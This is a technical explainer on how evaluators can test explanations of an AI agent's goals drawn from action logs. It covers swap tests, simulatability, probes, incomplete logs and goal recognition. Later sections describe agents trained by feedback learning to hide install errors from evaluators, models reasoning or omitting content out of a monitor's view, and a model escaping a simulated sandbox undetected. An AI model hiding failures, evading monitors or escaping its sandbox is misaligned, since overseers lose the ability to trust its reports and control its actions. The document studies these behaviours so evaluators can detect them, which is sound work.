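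The 38.4% came from a model that wrote its own reasoning and reply from the conversation alone and was rewarded only for the reply. The reasoning it learned to write made the examples worse than ordinary rationalisations did. An annotator trained only to predict an agent's actions could similarly produce reasons that are no use to anyone else.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a case where they had the original reasoning, because GPT-5-mini had written both the reasoning and the replies. Examples with that reasoning beat examples with reasoning that Qwen3-8B had added afterwards in 56.4% of 307 decided comparisons. This suggests that the original reasoning helps prediction, although GPT-5-mini may simply write better reasoning than Qwen3-8B. Zhu and colleagues caution that recovering an action from a piece of reasoning does not establish that the person reasoned that way.

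In the maze, for example, a second model would predict the move east at step 14 whether it was given the reason "it needs the key for the chest" or "it takes any key it can reach". Both reasons would therefore pass the test, although a vague one, such as "it is exploring", would fail.

### Swap the action

An evaluator can also ask the annotator to explain something the agent did not do. For example, the evaluator could change "move east" to "move west" at step 14 of the maze log and ask why the agent moved west. A good annotator should reply that the move makes little sense.

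The useful number is how much more often the annotator finds a convincing reason for real actions than for false ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing reason changes the odds that the action was real as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | real action) / P(convincing | false action)

If an annotator finds a convincing reason for 95% of real actions and 90% of false ones, finding one multiplies the odds that an action is real by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. That moves an even chance to 51%. If a second annotator finds one for 95% of real actions but only 20% of false ones, the odds are multiplied by 4.75, which moves an even chance to 83%. The first annotator's reasons carry almost no information about the agent, though they may be as well written as the second's.

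A weak annotator also takes more work to measure. An evaluator would need about 435 actions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 90% at the usual significance level.

The test is harder when the false action would suit a different goal. No sensible agent would move west at step 14, so an annotator could reject that move without knowing anything about this agent's goal. But if the log shows the agent passing a closed chest to fetch a second key, the false version could have it open the chest instead. An annotator that explains both versions equally well has not inferred what the detour shows about the agent's goal.

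Psychologists have run swap tests on people and call the result choice blindness. In the original experiments, participants chose the more attractive face from two photos, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photo. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with 50 people choosing the better of two chatbot responses. On some trials, the next page showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it and asked them why. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected a response that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

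Wu also told 15 language models, in a friendly tone, that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on their earlier reasoning to catch the error. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained its choice but no reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

These swaps involved the judges' own choices. An annotator explaining another agent's action has no earlier choice of its own to look back at, but it can compare the false action with the rest of the log. Its error rate could be higher or lower than Wu's figures, so evaluators need to measure it for their own annotator and kind of log.

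*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to choose secretly from ten options. Every run had identical text up to that point, so no particular choice, or reason for one, existed until the model answered. The model's explanations then varied with the option it had given. But when the text already contained a secret choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason. Models can therefore either report a reason already in the text or make one up after answering.

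### Predict new behaviour

An explanation should help its reader predict what the agent will do next time. Researchers call this property simulatability and have used it to evaluate explanations. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim discussed it in 2017, and in 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted the idea to language models under the name counterfactual simulatability. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a changed question. The explanation is precise if these inferences match what the model does, and general if it supports inferences about many other questions. If the reader can't infer an answer from the explanation, the changed question counts as unsimulatable.

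The two explanations of step 14, for example, lead to different predictions about spare keys once all the chests are open. The annotator has to commit to its prediction before it sees the new log, or it could adjust its explanation to fit the log.

Readers can often predict behaviour without any explanation, so the test needs a baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

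NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of readers' errors that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises their accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the NSG is 0.25. A negative value means that the explanation made readers less accurate.

Eighteen models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. A panel of five models, some of which were also among the 18, then predicted each model's answers for real cases that differed from the originals in one or two features. Seeing the explanations reduced the panel's errors by 11% to 37%, depending on which model had written the explanations. The reduction also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

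Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained this choice by a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The average NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the predictive value did not depend on special access to how the answer came about. This is encouraging for annotators, which also explain another system's behaviour from the outside. But an outsider can write a predictive explanation just by describing criteria that a sensible model would probably use, and those criteria may fail where the agent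 is unusual.

The new situations must be close enough to the old one to test the explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. Asking whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill would mostly test whether the reader can guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. The candidate goals must also predict different behavior in the new situations, which they rarely do in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests.

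### Use agents whose goals are known

None of these tests compares the annotator's answer with the truth. That comparison requires agents whose goals are already known, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their search-and-rescue agents' rules by hand. Training is a less reliable way to give an agent a known goal, because the agent may learn a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach. For example, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, but the agents learned to treat collecting keys as a goal.

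The set of agents should include unusual ones. An annotator that always answers "open chests" would score perfectly on a set of chest-openers but fail on key-collectors and agents that move at random. The evaluator also needs to know how well the goal can be inferred from the scene alone. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) measures this for simulated driving by having a language model pick a vehicle's goal from four options in random order, with or without an explanation of the vehicle's behaviour. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the model's accuracy without an explanation shows how much it can infer from the road and traffic.

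Success on constructed cases may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps others predict their answers. The method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

### Change the environment and watch

An evaluator who can run the agent can test two explanations by creating a situation in which they predict different actions. In the maze, the evaluator could remove the chest and return the agent to step 14. If the agent still goes east, it did not need the chest as a reason to fetch the key. If it goes elsewhere, the chest probably mattered, although the unfamiliar layout could also have confused it. Checking that the agent still goes east after other changes that should make no difference helps rule out confusion.

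A language model's environment is its prompt, so an inferred reason for its behaviour can be tested by editing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that runs such experiments automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an investigating model picks out behaviour that looks unexpected. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. A separate judge reviews how well the results support the proposed explanation.

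In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

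A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so evaluators can afford to run many. The measured changes are strong evidence about what in the prompt affects the behaviour. The written explanations are weaker evidence, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. An edit may change two things at once, and some behaviours, such as whether a story's heroine is named Sarah or Anna, shift with any rewording.

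This kind of experiment also does not show how the network produced the behaviour. With the locked door removed, Arghal and colleagues' agent still sometimes fetched the useless key, and the experiment did not explain why.

### Look inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues then examined the network of the same agent, GPT-OSS-20B, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They repeated this for every square to map the maze as the agent seemed to represent it.

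The maps were about 70% accurate. They usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were vague about walls. On 11-by-11 grids, where the main probe did best, it was 76% accurate and a simpler, linear probe was only 39% accurate, so the information was there but takes some computation to extract.

The decoded maps can help check explanations of an agent's mistakes. An agent that takes a wrong turn may have a different goal, or it may have the right goal and be wrong about where things are. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% on average were correct on the agent's decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps account for many of the failures. Some of these matches could be chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid, and a slightly misplaced goal can make a wrong move look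 right. The share of wrong moves that were correct on the map was highest, at 88%, in the most open grids that had any wrong moves.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves from its activations. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activations recorded after the agent had written its reasoning, and 42% of the time using activations recorded before. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The probe predicted longer sequences of moves better from the activations recorded before the reasoning, but even then it got the first five moves all right only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

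A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. Arghal and colleagues tested for this with activation patching, replacing some activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the agent's behaviour. Patching had an effect only when it covered all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. The link between the decoded maps and the agent's choices therefore remains a correlation.

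The probes also decoded beliefs and plans, but the goal came from the prompt. A probe could probably find the key's position in the activations of an agent that does not value keys. To show that the agent values the key, an evaluator would have to change how the network represents the key and see the agent's choices change.

More general tools for reading activations have not yet solved this. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model a transcript and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The model could also consult one of three tools that describe a network's activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, although similar tools had helped in audits of models with planted objectives. The three tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the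 other. For one of the tools, a judge found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

### Cars that explain their driving

Vision-language-action models control robots and cars directly from camera images and instructions. Many write out their reasoning before acting, so an evaluator can test the stated reason against the physical action. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the faithfulness gap as the mismatch between the written plan and the outcome of the actions.

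*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reasoning being faithful and being functional, meaning that it improves the driving. The strictest test of faithfulness is to overwrite part of the reasoning. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" and the car still keeps to its lane, the written decision did not control the car's action.

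That test is impractical to run throughout training, so they check for consistency instead. The model's output has four parts: a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre and a path. The check covers five links, from the image to the description, from each part to the next, and directly from the justification to the path. With R equal to 1 for a consistent link and 0 for an inconsistent one, the score is

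F = Π R(u, v)

so a single broken link brings it to zero. A faithful model must pass, but an unfaithful one can pass too, if it computes the path straight from the image and writes a matching account alongside.

Pinocchio is a critic trained to recognise inconsistent links, and its verdicts were used as a reward. The table compares this reward with others on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

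| Reward in training | Path error | All links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of annotated driving only) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that helps predict the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Reasoning that matches the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding reasoning for predicting the answer is similar to *Recon*'s reconstruction score, and here it made the reasoning slightly less consistent. Pinocchio did best, but it had an advantage because Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded this comparison and supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the verdicts, depending on the link.

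Foutter and colleagues also changed the environment by using an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. A model passed if its reasoning and its path both responded properly to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The model trained with Pinocchio passed in 7.6% of scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, passed in 4.6%. The difference is two scenes, and none of the models had trained on generated images, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

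The low scores are more informative than the ranking. The Pinocchio-trained model's path was a proper response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its reasoning was in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the model reacted well to a hazard it had not properly reasoned about. The opposite happened in a scene with an added cyclist, where the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

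## When the log is incomplete

An evaluator can test an explanation only against what the log contains, and most logs are incomplete. A recorder may crash, a developer may decide not to store the agent's instructions, or the agent may suppress its own error messages, and each kind of gap tends to cause a different mistake.

| Missing from the log | Example in the maze | Likely mistake by the annotator |
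|---|---|---|
| Some actions | A chest opens, but no entry shows the agent picking up a key | It treats a halfway state as the end of the run, or decides that the run is impossible |
| Observations | The annotator has a map of the whole maze, but the agent could see only nearby squares | It takes a wrong turn as a sign of what the agent wants |
| Instructions and memory | A user asked for spare keys, or the agent had notes from an earlier run | It concludes that the agent values keys, or can't explain how the agent found a chest so quickly |
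| Reasoning | The agent took a second key in case the next chest needed two | It fills in the most familiar reason |
| Whole runs | The developer kept only runs in which the agent opened every chest | It overrates the agent's competence and takes the developer's filter for the agent's goal |

Captions can hide observations too, and *Motif* could reward only events that the game's text messages mentioned.

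The annotator can also know more than the agent did. When Arghal and colleagues first let language-model agents see only part of a maze, the agents backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends. An annotator with the full map could easily conclude that something in the dead ends attracted them. A record of what the agents had seen would show that they already knew about some of these dead ends, so ignorance alone would not explain the detours. Their written reasoning suggested that they concentrated on the current square and ignored their earlier moves. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, did this. An annotator would need the map, the observations and the reasoning to explain the detours correctly.

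Filtering out whole runs can hide the difference between two goals. Suppose a chest-opener opens every chest in 90 of 100 runs and a key-collector does so in 40. If the developer keeps only those runs, both sets of logs show an agent that always opens every chest. The annotator never sees the 60 runs in which the key-collector ran out of time while fetching spare keys.

### Recognising a goal from part of a plan

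In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues published a study of how well language models recognize an agent's goal when some of its actions are missing from the log. The study uses four standard planning domains, which are small artificial worlds with exact rules. In Blocks World, an agent stacks lettered blocks into towers. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots has long plans with many objects to track. Campus is much simpler, with short plans and two possible goals.

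Each problem starts from a complete plan. A program keeps each action with a fixed probability of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% and drops the rest, so gaps can appear anywhere. The remaining actions are accurate and in the right order. There are 429 problems at each of these levels and 163 with the full plan. At the 10% level, a Blocks World log averages 1.8 actions, and the recogniser has to choose among about 20 goals.

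The baseline is an older method with no language model. It uses landmarks, which are actions that any agent pursuing a given goal must take at some point. A goal's score is the share of its landmarks that appear in the log:

score(G, O) = |{l ∈ L(G) : l ∈ O}| / |L(G)|

The score for a goal G is the fraction of its landmarks, L(G), that appear in the list of observed actions, O. In a maze with three keys and one chest, an agent that wants all three keys must pick up each of them, so that goal has three landmarks. Any key opens the chest, so the chest goal's only landmark is opening it. A log with only two key pickups scores 2/3 for the keys and 0 for the chest. If one of those pickups is missing from the log, the score for the keys falls to 1/3, but this doesn't create a contradiction that the method has to resolve.

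The language models received each problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning, with no worked examples. They had to score the goals before explaining their answer. The prompt described the observations as a list of actions the agent had performed, but did not mention that other actions might be missing.

A recogniser counts as correct if the true goal is among those tied for the top score. The table shows accuracy at each level, and precision at only the lowest and highest levels. Precision divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named, so a correct answer that names four goals counts as a quarter.

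| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision, 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 39.4 to 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 | 27.6 to 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 14.9 to 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 16.4 to 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 3.0 to 23.9 |

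GPT-4o dates from 2024, GPT-OSS-20B from 2025, and GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen model from early 2026. All four are well behind the best current models, so the kinds of mistake they made are more useful than their exact scores.

GPT-OSS looks much better than the baseline at 10%, but it named an average of 4.9 goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and its precision was lower. An evaluator who needs a shortlist might prefer GPT-OSS at that level, but one who needs a single answer would do better with the landmark method.

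GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by ten points when the share of evidence it received first rose, from 10% to 30%. The average number of goals it named also fell, from 4.6 to 2.0, because it was ruling out goals without enough evidence. In one Blocks World problem, it narrowed the list to a few goals, including the true one, but then chose another because one observed action satisfied part of it.

In Blocks World, the extra evidence helped GPT-4o eliminate goals. It named about five goals per problem after seeing 10% of the plan and two after seeing all of it, and these included the right goal 43.5% and 41.3% of the time. Picking the same number of goals at random would include the right one about 26% and 10% of the time. Gusmão and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh on GPT-4o's Blocks World results when they conclude, from its accuracy of about 44% at both extremes, that it relied on its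 prior and failed to use the extra evidence. In Dock-Worker Robots, however, GPT-4o was right only 25% of the time with the full plan, no better than random picks.

Long plans caused trouble even when nothing was missing. The next table gives accuracy with every action shown.

| | Candidate goals | Actions in the plan | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 2.0 | 5.4 | 100 | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
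| Blocks World | 20.3 | 14.5 | 100 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 41.3 |
| Driverlog | 7.1 | 21.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 46.4 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 51.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 53.6 | 25.0 |

GPT-OSS may have done best partly because it worked through each problem at length. It produced 6,800 to 11,200 tokens per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The scores came first, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to give them immediately. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen produced even more text but often returned an empty answer.

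The landmark method needs an exact formal description of the environment. Planning researchers have one for each test domain, but an evaluator with a web-browsing agent's log usually does not.

### Halfway states and impossible moves

The explanations often contradicted the scores and were a poor guide to what determined them. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-4o justified giving every goal the same score by claiming that none specifically involved the block the agent had put down, although several did. In another, it identified facts that would have distinguished the goals but still scored them all equally. With 70% of the actions shown, it gave a wrong goal a score of 1.0 and cited as evidence two blocks that did not appear in the observed actions.

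GPT-OSS usually worked out which facts would be true after the observed actions and counted how many matched each goal. This is sensible if the log is complete. In one problem where the log included only 10% of the actions, all four facts of a wrong goal were true after the last observed action, so GPT-OSS ranked that goal first. The agent was passing through that state on its way to a different goal.

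GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with a complete log. The agent put block U on T and then C on U, which exactly matched one candidate goal. GPT-5.4's output mentioned the match but gave a taller tower a higher score, on the grounds that the agent might still be building. A matching state could be the goal or a step toward it, depending on whether the run has ended, and the prompt did not include that information.

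Missing actions also produced sequences that broke the rules. An agent in Blocks World can hold only one block at a time, so a log in which it lifts two in a row must have lost the step where it put the first one down. Models reacted to this in very different ways:

- Qwen pointed out that the agent could not pick up C while holding E, called the sequence impossible and stopped there.
- GPT-OSS gave all 21 goals in one problem the same score because the actions were inconsistent, but in another it ignored the inconsistency and carried on.
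- GPT-5.4 noticed that an agent had lifted P with its hand already full, continued anyway and correctly identified the goal from the later placement of P on A.

An apparent rule violation can reveal a step missing from the log. For example, if a maze log shows the agent opening a chest that requires a key, but the last recorded inventory was empty, the agent must have picked up a key in between. An annotator told that the log has gaps can infer this step, but not whether the agent made a detour for the key or just came across it.

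Random gaps are probably easier to handle than most real ones, because they don't consistently remove one type of event. A log may also stop before the agent has finished. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) tested a trained system on human activity with eight possible intentions. The system identified the right intention 67.2% of the time from the first quarter of an episode and 81.4% from the first three quarters. With only the first quarter, it did about as well as a simple classifier that was given only the names of the actions.

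*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that a model trained to infer goals was right about 36% of the time when given half a run and 56% when given the whole run. Several other models in the comparison did slightly worse with the whole run than with 90% of it, even though the last step was the goal itself. These models averaged over all the steps and received no signal that the run had ended, so the most informative step had little more influence than any other.

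### When evaluators see only the log

Gaps in the log can also affect how an agent behaves if its training depends on people who see only part of what it does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs and choose the better one, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when these people see only a log.

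An evaluator who sees a log o has some belief B about which full runs could have produced it. Let G be the true return of a run. The evaluator's estimate is the average return over the possible runs, weighted by that belief:

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Here s is a full run. If the estimate is above the true return, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is below, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use the average of each error to define two failures, both relative to another policy, usually the one that is truly best:

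- Deceptive inflation is behaviour that increases overestimation and also raises the evaluator's estimate of the return.
- Overjustification is behaviour that reduces underestimation but lowers the true return.

In an everyday example of overjustification, a PhD student spends all of a one-hour meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

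Lang and colleagues consider the case where each state always produces the same log entry. They prove that if ordinary RLHF then selects a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that RLHF would not have selected.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The agent can run the install command with an option that discards error messages. If the installation fails with this option on, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried to install it. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones. The last two columns show the evaluator's estimates if they think a silent log has a 50% or 90% chance of hiding a failure.

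| After installing the drivers, the agent | Log entry for CUDA | True return | Estimate at 50% suspicion | Estimate at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Fails openly | Error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | None | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Does not try | None | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

When the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. With these numbers, hiding errors benefits the agent until the evaluator's suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where predicted.

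Making the evaluator more suspicious does not solve the problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. An open attempt then has an expected return of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion rates the silent log at −4.4, below the open attempt's −2.5, so the agent learns during training to make the bad attempt where the evaluator can see it, which is called overjustification.

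### What feedback can still establish

Ordinary RLHF makes things worse by assuming that evaluators see everything. A better algorithm could take their limited view into account. Lang and colleagues show that even if the algorithm knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, the returns it infers could be any function of the form

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a change to the returns that the evaluator's choices cannot reveal. G′ has to average to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every log they might see, and some reward function has to be able to produce it. In the paper's notation, G′ belongs to ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. If the only such change is zero, feedback fixes the return function up to the constant, and so fixes the best policy.

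In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the option that hides errors, so we can infer only the average return of the two cases from the evaluator's feedback. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, and the true return is 11 in both. The evaluator would make exactly the same choices if the returns were 21 with the option and 1 without it. An agent trained on those returns would always use the option, whereas potential shaping doesn't change the best policy.

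In another example from the paper, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation adds nothing to the log unless the agent asks for a long report, which the evaluator would rather not read. In this example the comparisons do determine the return function, because any change that is invisible in one log would show up in another.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with an algorithm that models the evaluator's limited view in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The other algorithm found it in three settings, although they attributed one success to luck because the theory did not determine the outcome. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. A good model is still hard to build, because beliefs differ between people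 and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state.

The theory is about human evaluators, but an annotator that scores runs from a partial log is in much the same position. Training agents on its scores would reward them for producing logs that look good to it. Anyone who later evaluates those logs should give less weight to the absence of errors, because the agent may have learned to leave errors out of the log.

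### How much silence is worth

Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a harmful aim. An agent with this aim always deletes a certain file, and one without it never does. The log shows no deletion. How reassuring this is depends on c, the probability that the log would have recorded a deletion:

P(harmful | no record) = 0.1(1 − c) / [0.1(1 − c) + 0.9]

If the log records 95% of deletions, the probability of the harmful aim is 0.005/0.905, or about 0.0055. If it records only 10%, the probability is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. The first log almost rules out the harmful aim, while the second barely changes the evaluator's estimate. The two logs could be identical, so an annotator that has only the text can't tell which conclusion is right.

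If the evaluator considers the two recording rates equally likely, the chance of silence from a harmful agent is the average of 0.05 and 0.90, or 0.475. The probability of a harmful aim is then about 0.050, so silence is much weaker evidence against a harmful aim than it would be if the recording were known to have worked.

The result also depends on the assumption that a harmful agent always deletes the file. Such an agent may instead wait for a better opportunity. If it deletes the file in only half of its runs, and a log that records 95% of deletions shows none, the probability that the agent is harmful is about 0.055, ten times the earlier figure.

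More logs help only if their gaps are independent. Suppose a harmful agent deletes a file in each of 20 runs, and each deletion has its own 10% chance of appearing in the log. The chance that all 20 are missing is about 12%, so finding no deletions lowers the probability of a harmful aim from a prior of 0.1 to about 0.013. But if the 10% is the chance that the recorder covers the relevant folder, the logs will show either all the deletions or none. Finding none then lowers the probability only to about 0.091, however many runs the evaluator reads.

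### Reasoning that never reaches the log

An agent's written reasoning can fill some of these gaps, though it is often missing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that reading this reasoning may help reveal a model's goals, values and reasons for acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

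Sometimes a log lacks the model's reasoning because the company that runs the model withheld it. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked what the main providers return to their customers. OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could return reasoning in full or as a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left it out by default, so a log may lack reasoning only because nobody changed that setting.

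Models can also do more work without writing anything. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make advanced models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

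*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Choosing between a key and a chest is far easier than these problems, so a current model in the maze could plan its whole route without leaving any trace of the plan.

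Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was very good at controlling what it wrote, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test for this did not exist yet. Evaluators may find out later that the reasoning in their old logs was less reliable than they had assumed.

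The institute also tested how much a monitor misses when it sees only actions. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

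Developers may find it hard to reverse this trend because it seems to come from the same improvements that make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing if they have lower perplexity after initial training, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence of the link with perplexity and calls on all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

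An annotator should treat missing reasoning as missing data, not as evidence that the agent had no plan or acted on the simplest reason that fits its actions.

### What to record and what to tell the annotator

A developer who expects someone to infer goals from a log can make this much easier by recording a few extra things:

- A number for every step, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap, and a marker that shows whether the run finished, timed out or crashed.
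- The observations exactly as the agent received them, along with its full instructions and any notes or memory it carried into the run.
- The agent's reasoning, or a statement of why it is absent. If the provider reports how many tokens the reasoning took, that number can distinguish hidden reasoning from none at all.
- The total number of runs and the rule for discarding any of them, ideally with a random sample of the discarded ones.
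- The results of important actions, from a recorder that the agent cannot change. In the CUDA example, a separate check of whether the installation had been attempted would distinguish a hidden failure from a decision not to try.

The developer can also measure how much the log misses by causing events on purpose. If someone deletes 100 harmless files and the log records 95 of the deletions, the true recording rate is probably between 89% and 98%. With the earlier prior of 10%, the probability of a harmful aim would be between about 0.2% and 1.2% if the log showed no deletions by the agent. The test deletions need to use every method available to the agent, since an agent trying to hide a deletion would choose a method that the log misses.

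The prompt should include this information. For a Blocks World log with half its actions missing, it could explain that the list contains about half of the agent's actions, that an apparently impossible move probably follows a missing one, and that the last entry may not be the end of the run. For the deletion example, it should give the recording rate and ask the annotator to estimate how likely the absence of a record would be under each possible aim. It should also allow the annotator to answer that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

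Gusmão and colleagues suggest having the model reason before it gives scores and update a description of the state after each action. They also recommend varying the order of the candidate goals, because the models paid less attention to those in the middle of the list and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. They did not test these changes or a prompt that mentions missing steps.

An evaluator can test such a prompt on a complete log from an agent whose goal is known. The evaluator runs the annotator on the full log, removes the steps that best identify the goal, and runs it again. The annotator's confidence should fall. If its answer and confidence stay the same, its answer did not depend on those steps, and it will probably be just as confident about a log with real gaps.

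## When the agent's objective is not the stated goal

An annotator can misread even a complete log if the agent is pursuing something other than what its developers asked for. Suppose the maze agent, already holding a key, walks past a closed chest and fetches another key. An annotator that knows the developers wanted the agent to open chests will probably write that it took an inefficient route. No one can disprove this from the log, because behaviour alone doesn't show how much of a detour comes from the agent's aim and how much from its mistakes.

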